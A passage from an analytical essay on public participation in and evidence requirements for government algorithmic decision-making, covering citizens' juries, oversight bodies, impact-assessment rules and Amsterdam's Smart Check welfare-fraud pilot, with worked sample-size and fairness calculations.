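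The panel also considered an algorithm that estimates whether people involved in stalking cases will cause or suffer serious harm. It was concerned about false positives and false negatives, and asked to see the project again after further development. This system is much closer to an automated public decision than the chatbot, but the report gives no error rates and doesn't say whether the project came back. The chatbot changes are more concrete, but they probably required little of the force. The report also credits the chatbot with helping the force answer calls faster than most other forces, but doesn't separate the chatbot's effect from other causes.

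### New York's task force

In 2017, the New York City council member James Vacca proposed that city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to make decisions about people. The council instead passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which created a task force to recommend how agencies should disclose and explain their automated decisions, and how they should deal with people harmed by them. Its members included officials, academics and representatives of advocacy groups.

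The task force couldn't require an agency to give it information, and the city didn't have to follow its recommendations. In 2019 some members complained publicly that the city would not give them details of the systems it was using. Without those details they could discuss principles, but they couldn't work out who was worse off because of a particular algorithm or check whether it treated people fairly.

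The task force's final report, in November 2019, contained mostly general recommendations. The mayor responded by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer. The task force may also have helped to bring about a law, passed in 2022, that requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. There is no well-known case of an agency changing or withdrawing an algorithm because of the task force's advice.

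### Citizens' juries on explanations

In 2019, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office helped organise two citizens' juries on how organisations should explain AI decisions. One jury met in Coventry and the other in Manchester, each with 18 people sitting for five days. They heard from expert witnesses and discussed four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders to offer rehabilitation. For each scenario, they weighed a more accurate system that nobody could explain against a less accurate one that provided reasons for its decisions.

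The jurors generally preferred accuracy to explanations in the medical scenarios, but thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. The difference makes sense, because a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment, while a rejected applicant can use the reasons to challenge the decision or improve her next application. If people had been asked in a survey whether they want explanations from AI, nearly all of them would probably have said yes, and the results would not have shown this difference.

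The juries had no power over any organisation. They had plenty of time and expert help, but they considered only hypothetical systems. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, published guidance that drew on the juries' work and told organisations to fit explanations to the context. The guidance is not legally binding, and the two bodies might have reached the same conclusion without the juries. The juries helped to state values and negotiate a trade-off, but nobody asked them to check later whether employers or police forces were giving better explanations.

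### Majorities, missing voices and powerless consultation

Feffer and colleagues' results suggest that a majority could use participation to impose its preferences on everyone else. Rahwan's version of society in the loop offers some protection, because people would also identify fundamental rights that the system must respect. A vote could not then bring back the Dutch nationality indicator. But rights don't settle every question that divides a majority from a minority. If cut-offs of 70 and 90 are both lawful, people who never claim benefits can outvote claimants on which to use, even though only claimants will go without money while they wait for a review.

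Choosing participants to mirror the population can still leave out the people a decision affects. If 5% of adults claim housing benefit, a representative jury of 18 will contain about one claimant on average, and sometimes none. An agency can recruit more of them, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council, but then it has to decide how much weight to give their views relative to those of taxpayers. WeBuildAI, which had to balance the views of four groups, asked the participants themselves to set the weights.

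Agencies often find it easier to consult people who speak for those affected than to consult the affected people themselves. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a study of a municipal algorithm in which the outside participants were ombudsmen and civil society organisations, chosen because they protect citizens from administrative harm. They may well know more about such harm than any individual claimant does, but they can't consent for claimants.

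In the West Midlands, one committee member told Oswald and colleagues that the committee tried hard to consider how the public would see a project, but that some voices were missing. Community representatives said they were unsure what the committee did and feared they didn't know enough about technology to contribute. Other interviewees said the committee needed their experience of policing. This seems right for questions about how officers will use a prediction, but to judge whether 38% is acceptable, a resident also needs someone to explain that it means 62 of every 100 people flagged are flagged wrongly.

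Some people choose not to take part, and *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation. A resident who thinks the police should not predict crimes at all has little reason to help them choose the data for those predictions. An agency that counts only the people who attend will overestimate support for its plans.

*The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue", where people stop taking part. People who help to build a system may also have no control over it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* proposes assembling AI from parts that many people contribute, but acknowledges that the researchers built and ran the test systems themselves.

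There is a reasonable case for keeping such bodies advisory, since voters can remove the West Midlands commissioner but did not elect the ethics committee. The committee's influence on the gun and knife project also shows that advice can matter without a veto. But this influence lasts only as long as senior officers want to listen, and several interviewees said police staff changed jobs so often that the committee had to keep rebuilding relationships. Green's institutional oversight would give the public a veto.

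A less drastic reform is to publish what happens to each piece of advice, as Oswald and colleagues recommend for the West Midlands. This would also help outsiders judge participation in general. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, finds their documentation uneven. It proposes a public atlas that grades the evidence for each project and lets communities dispute what it records about them. If the invented benefit agency had refused three requests from a panel of claimants to stop withholding money before a review, anyone could then look up the requests and the reasons for refusing them.

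## Requiring evidence before and during use

The hypothetical agency's panel of claimants could only ask it to change the fraud model. Green's proposed institutional oversight would require the agency to publish its evidence and then get public approval before it scored any claims. Green doubts that reviewers can do what most policies ask of them, so he would presume that human review does not work until the agency shows that it does.

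### Green's two stages

In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses fail immediately because they cross what Green calls a red line. His examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. Many scholars and campaigners want governments to ban both because greater accuracy would not remove the injustice they object to.

If the use is permissible, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by testing rather than by officials' feelings about it. The agency must show that its records measure the outcome it cares about and that the algorithm predicts accurately and fairly for this task. It must also disclose the source code, training data and development process. The standard is higher when an error would do more harm.

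| | Less trustworthy algorithm | More trustworthy algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little need for discretion | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides |
| Great need for discretion | People decide alone | People mostly or entirely decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

The invented fraud model is used for two tasks that belong in different rows. Choosing which files to read first is mostly prediction, so a good model could do it almost unaided. Deciding whether to stop someone's rent money also requires weighing hardship against the risk of loss, which is difficult to reduce to a rule. An official should make that decision, and should see the model's score only if research shows that it helps.

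The report must then show that officials can work with the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick enough for comparing several designs, and then testing the best designs on the officials who would use them. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggest that it will improve decisions. It also needs a plan for monitoring officials afterwards, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

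Laboratory tests could lead an agency to reject a useful tool. The Colorado child-protection teams seem to have done well because they had information about each family that the model lacked. Volunteers who see only a short profile on a screen don't have that information, so an agency that rejected every tool that failed with volunteers might have rejected the one used in Colorado.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead. For cities, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The department publishes a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes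 a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. This is a much weaker check than the council's vote, because the agency has to answer critical comments but still makes the decision itself.

The procedure would also shift responsibility for a bad system toward the agency's leaders. They would have stated in a signed report that the algorithm was suitable and that their staff could oversee it, so they would find it harder to blame a reviewer later. They also have the control that Rahwan's argument requires and that reviewers often lack.

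### Cost, delay and politics

Requiring evidence costs money. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam estimated it spent €500,000 on a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, before abandoning it. Robodebt cost far more, but most untested systems don't fail on that scale. Suppose one untested system in 100 causes a scandal that costs €100 million. The expected loss is €1 million per system, so spending €535,000 on each is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about half of the scandals. Spending that much on a system that sorts incoming post would not be worthwhile, and Green would apply his procedure only where the stakes are high enough.

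Delay can also hurt people. If a new tool would cut wrongful flags from 10% of claims to 8%, the invented agency wrongly flags an extra 200 people in every 10,000 while it waits for approval. But a tool that raised wrongful flags from 8% to 10% would harm just as many people if the agency used it without waiting, and nobody knows in advance which kind of tool the agency has bought. A trial in which half the cases get the tool immediately, as in Colorado, reduces the harm from waiting.

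The most serious objection is probably that politics could distort these decisions. Councillors could approve a harmful tool because voters dislike benefit claimants, or reject a good one because they fear bad press. Vendors can afford to write longer comments than claimants can. Red lines would help against an oppressive majority, but politicians have to set those too. One reply is that choosing a fraud model is already a political decision, which officials and vendors now make with less scrutiny. This convinces me that the evidence should be published, but less so that a council should have the final say on every tool.

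### What would count as adequate evidence

A duty to provide evidence should specify what the study measures, because an agency could satisfy a loosely worded duty with a flattering study. The study should test the official and the algorithm together, because a reviewer can make an accurate algorithm's decisions worse. It should compare their results with current practice over the same period, preferably by assigning cases at random. It should report wrongful flags separately from missed frauds, and give both figures for each group the agency is worried about.

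The study must also be large enough. Suppose the current process wrongly flags 10% of claims and the agency hopes to reduce this to 8%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of claims it needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

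The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The agency needs about 3,200 claims in each of the two groups, or 6,400 in total. To detect a fall from 10% to 9%, it would need about 13,500 in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required. It would need still more if each official handled many claims, since an unusually strict official would affect every claim they handled.

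Missed fraud is much harder to measure. Only 2% of the invented agency's claims are fraudulent, so 3,200 claims contain about 64 frauds. To detect a fall from 75% to 65% in the share of frauds it catches, the agency needs about 326 frauds in each group, or about 16,300 claims per group. It would also have to investigate claims that nobody had flagged. A trial big enough to show that fewer honest people face investigation may therefore be far too small to show whether more fraud gets through.

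Before the trial, the agency should write down what result would end it, such as wrongful flags running three percentage points above the current rate. If it sets this rule after seeing the results, it can choose one that lets the trial continue. The rule should also allow for repeated checks, which raise the chance of a false alarm. If the agency tests at the 5% significance level after each fifth of the cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A stricter threshold at each check can correct for this, although an agency may prefer some false alarms to leaving a harmful tool running.

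### What governments already require

Canada's requirements are among the more demanding. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting a system into production. They must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department can change a system's impact level only by completing a new assessment with updated information, not by adding safeguards afterwards.

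At every level, departments must test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before production, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). From level 2 upwards, they also need a peer review under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. These checks provide evidence about the algorithm, but they don't test how officials use it or give anyone outside government a vote.

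Existing Canadian systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). There seems to be little public evidence on how many did. A published assessment shows that a department answered the questions. If none is published, an outsider can't easily tell whether the department ignored the rule or has no system that needs an assessment. Canada also has a federal AI register, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines what the register reveals and omits, including about staff discretion and the uncertainty of the algorithm's output.

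Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how most kinds of high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm and in what ways, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong. They must then notify a supervisory authority, which does not have to approve the assessment. A body could comply by describing its reviewers without showing that they catch any errors. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, Article 27 will not apply to stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, so there is no compliance to measure yet.

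The American memorandum M-25-21, which is in force, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, write an impact assessment and monitor the system during use. Most public information about compliance comes from the agencies themselves.

Public registers require less evidence. The UK government requires central departments to publish a standard record for certain algorithmic tools. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. The number has grown since. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check, lists the data the model used, three impact assessments and the steps at which officials would review its output. The entry was still online in September 2025, marked "out of use", and still included the city's pre-pilot claims that the model was fairer and more effective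 than its staff. It gives neither error rates nor the pilot's results.

| Duty | Before use | During use | What the public can do | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's directive | Publish an impact assessment; test for accuracy and bias; obtain peer review from level 2 | Update the assessment | Read it | In force; deadline for existing systems passed in June 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Assess risks to fundamental rights and notify an authority | Update the assessment when facts change | Read a summary for some systems | From 2 December 2027 |
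| US memorandum M-25-21 | Test and write an impact assessment | Monitor; stop use that doesn't comply | Give feedback where the agency seeks it | In force; deadline passed in April 2026 |
| UK and Dutch registers | Describe the tool | Keep the entry up to date | Read it | Operating, with gaps |

In 2022 Green found no policy that required an agency to test officials and the algorithm together before use. Britain now has non-binding guidance that comes close. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports that a government testing framework recommends checking whether override mechanisms work and whether non-technical users can spot biased or invented output. The framework also gives an illustrative pass mark, which requires reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, but this does not measure whether the rest wrongly accuse people or let fraud through.

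### Evidence from vendors, and what accuracy hides

Agencies buy most of their AI systems, so they often depend on vendors for evidence. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of American state and local governments gives to vendors, using 39 completed forms and interviews with nine vendors and ten public-sector staff. Agencies hoped to use the forms to assess risk, while vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that agencies would need to make a decision. The coalition mainly checked whether vendors had answered every question.

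Vendors said little for several reasons, including legal risk and the fact that competitors could read the public forms. Kuehnert and colleagues don't recommend dropping the form, because it can start a conversation between agencies and vendors, but they think agencies also need other kinds of evaluation. The best time for an agency to obtain the right to test the system on its own cases is before it signs the contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

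Even a correctly reported accuracy figure can hide how much individual results depend on the way a system is set up. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in, for example, the wording of the instructions. Accuracy, measured against labels from human coders, stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different set-ups. If a fraud model behaved like this, the woman with two jobs might score 78 under one version and 60 under another, while the agency's reported accuracy stayed the same.

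When Yorke left out the difficult cases by keeping only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. Agreement also did not prove that a label was correct, since all eight gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had given a different one.

The results for human review are perhaps the most worrying. One common safeguard sends outputs to a person when the model's confidence is low. With the same cut-off, the share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Part of this range may come from how Yorke extracted the confidence scores, which in some set-ups may not have related to the final answer. The experiment also covered only one task and one older model, and it did not affect anyone's benefits.

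Yorke also compared 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services. The documents call for testing and human oversight, but mostly leave the choice of measures and pass marks to the organisations involved. Yorke proposes a short assurance record that states the version tested, the cases left out, how individual results vary, who is responsible, what would trigger action and what remains untested. The last item might be the most useful to a claimant's lawyer. Nobody has tested whether such records would improve decisions.

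### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to apply these safeguards properly when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The system was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

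The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and any earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One official would then check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

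The city designed its first bias test sensibly, running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having investigators re-examine the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. Removing nationality had not made the model neutral. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged at almost double the rate of people with a Western one.

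The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, whereas the model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often.

### Four measures of fairness

Whether the model was unfair to foreigners depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
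| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, where its flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

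This can happen whenever the groups differ in how often their applications contain errors. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, with errors in 600 applications in the first and 400 in the second. In each group, a model catches half the errors, and a third of its flags are wrong. In the first group it makes 300 correct flags and 150 wrong ones, so it flags 150 of the 400 applicants without errors, or 37.5%. In the second it makes 200 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so it flags 100 of the 600 applicants without errors, or 16.7%. The flags are equally reliable in both groups, but an applicant without errors is more than twice as likely to face an investigation in the first group.

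The city chose to equalise the second measure in the table, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A more accurate model can improve several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports is wrong to say that improving one will always worsen another when the groups' true error rates differ. But an imperfect model generally can't equalise all of them, and choosing which one to equalise is a question of values that bias tests can't settle, of the kind that Rahwan wanted society to decide.

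To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Applications that deserved investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. For applications that didn't deserve it, the city did the reverse. In the next test the nationality gap almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that migrant women, for example, might still be worse off even if migrants as a whole were not.

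### The people Smart Check was for

In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. The council's questions led the developers to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop the experiment, saying it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate.

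The city went ahead with the pilot, which its data protection officer, a personal data commission and Deloitte had approved. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it, and one member felt that the council was "being informed" and had no vote. Under Green's procedure, councillors would have had the Participation Council's advice and could have refused permission.

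The Participation Council could influence the details of Smart Check but not whether the city went ahead with it. The project manager doubted that the council would ever have supported it, and he may be right. The council objected to the city profiling applicants at all to catch so few of them, and a better bias score could not have resolved that objection.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

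In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so this cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

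Chance may explain some of the gap. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the relative difference would be the same, but a gap at least that large would arise only about one time in 30. Judging the strength of the evidence therefore requires the sample sizes and error rates as well as the relative difference.

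The city's own account is more favourable. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, the number of false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The first two claims are hard to reconcile with the findings of Lighthouse Reports, which used figures the city had supplied. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two methods were compared. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Pulitzer Center's account says a person also reviewed each application.

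The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023, although the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024.

The evidence did matter in Amsterdam, because an elected politician stopped a project that his officials had worked on for years, before it became routine. But the city had required that unwanted discrimination be ruled out with certainty, which no trial of any size could have done. The caseworkers couldn't have met that standard either, yet Amsterdam went back to their screening, which its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has also postponed a promised report on human bias several times. Loek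 Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". A rule that also required evidence from the old process would have made the city correct its caseworkers' bias or explain why it hadn't.

### Evidence before use, or evidence before restriction

Evidence requirements can also protect a system from regulation. If a government may restrict an algorithm only after somebody proves that it causes harm, its operator benefits when nobody studies its effects.

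In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers can more easily document familiar, easily measured harms, and companies control much of the information about their own systems. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. Casper and his colleagues still want policymakers to consider evidence, and they want the first regulations to produce it. They list 15 goals for doing so.

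In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should be based on evidence, but they don't recommend waiting for it. They want policy to speed up the production of evidence, and they treat disagreement among experts as a reason to look for ways to do so. Beckwith (2025) notes in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy* that they also recognise that what counts as credible evidence varies between policy areas.

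The two papers mostly concern companies that develop AI, and their positions overlap more than their titles suggest. The remaining dispute is over what a government should do while the evidence is still weak, when who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the data.

Suppose a fraud tool raises wrongful flags from 8% to 10%, and a study compares 800 claims with the tool and 800 without it. The study has only about a 29% chance of detecting the harm. If the agency may use the tool until someone proves it harmful, the tool will stay in use about 71% of the time. If the agency must first prove that the tool reduces wrongful flags, this one will almost never pass. But the stricter rule can also block a useful tool. If a tool cut wrongful flags from 10% to 8%, the same study would miss the improvement about 71% of the time, and the agency could not use the tool.

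There is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on the agency when public decisions are automated. The agency chooses whether to adopt the tool, holds the records and can assign cases at random, while a claimant sees only her own letter. Australia's income averaging lasted as long as it did partly because officials held the damaging legal advice and outsiders had to prove the problem one appeal at a time.

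A government could allow limited use of a model while it waits for evidence. It could let the hypothetical agency use its model on about 3,200 claims and handle another 3,200 in the old way, on the condition that an official reads the file before the agency stops any payment. Those numbers are large enough to detect a fall in wrongful flags from 10% to 8%. The permission would expire if the agency published no results.
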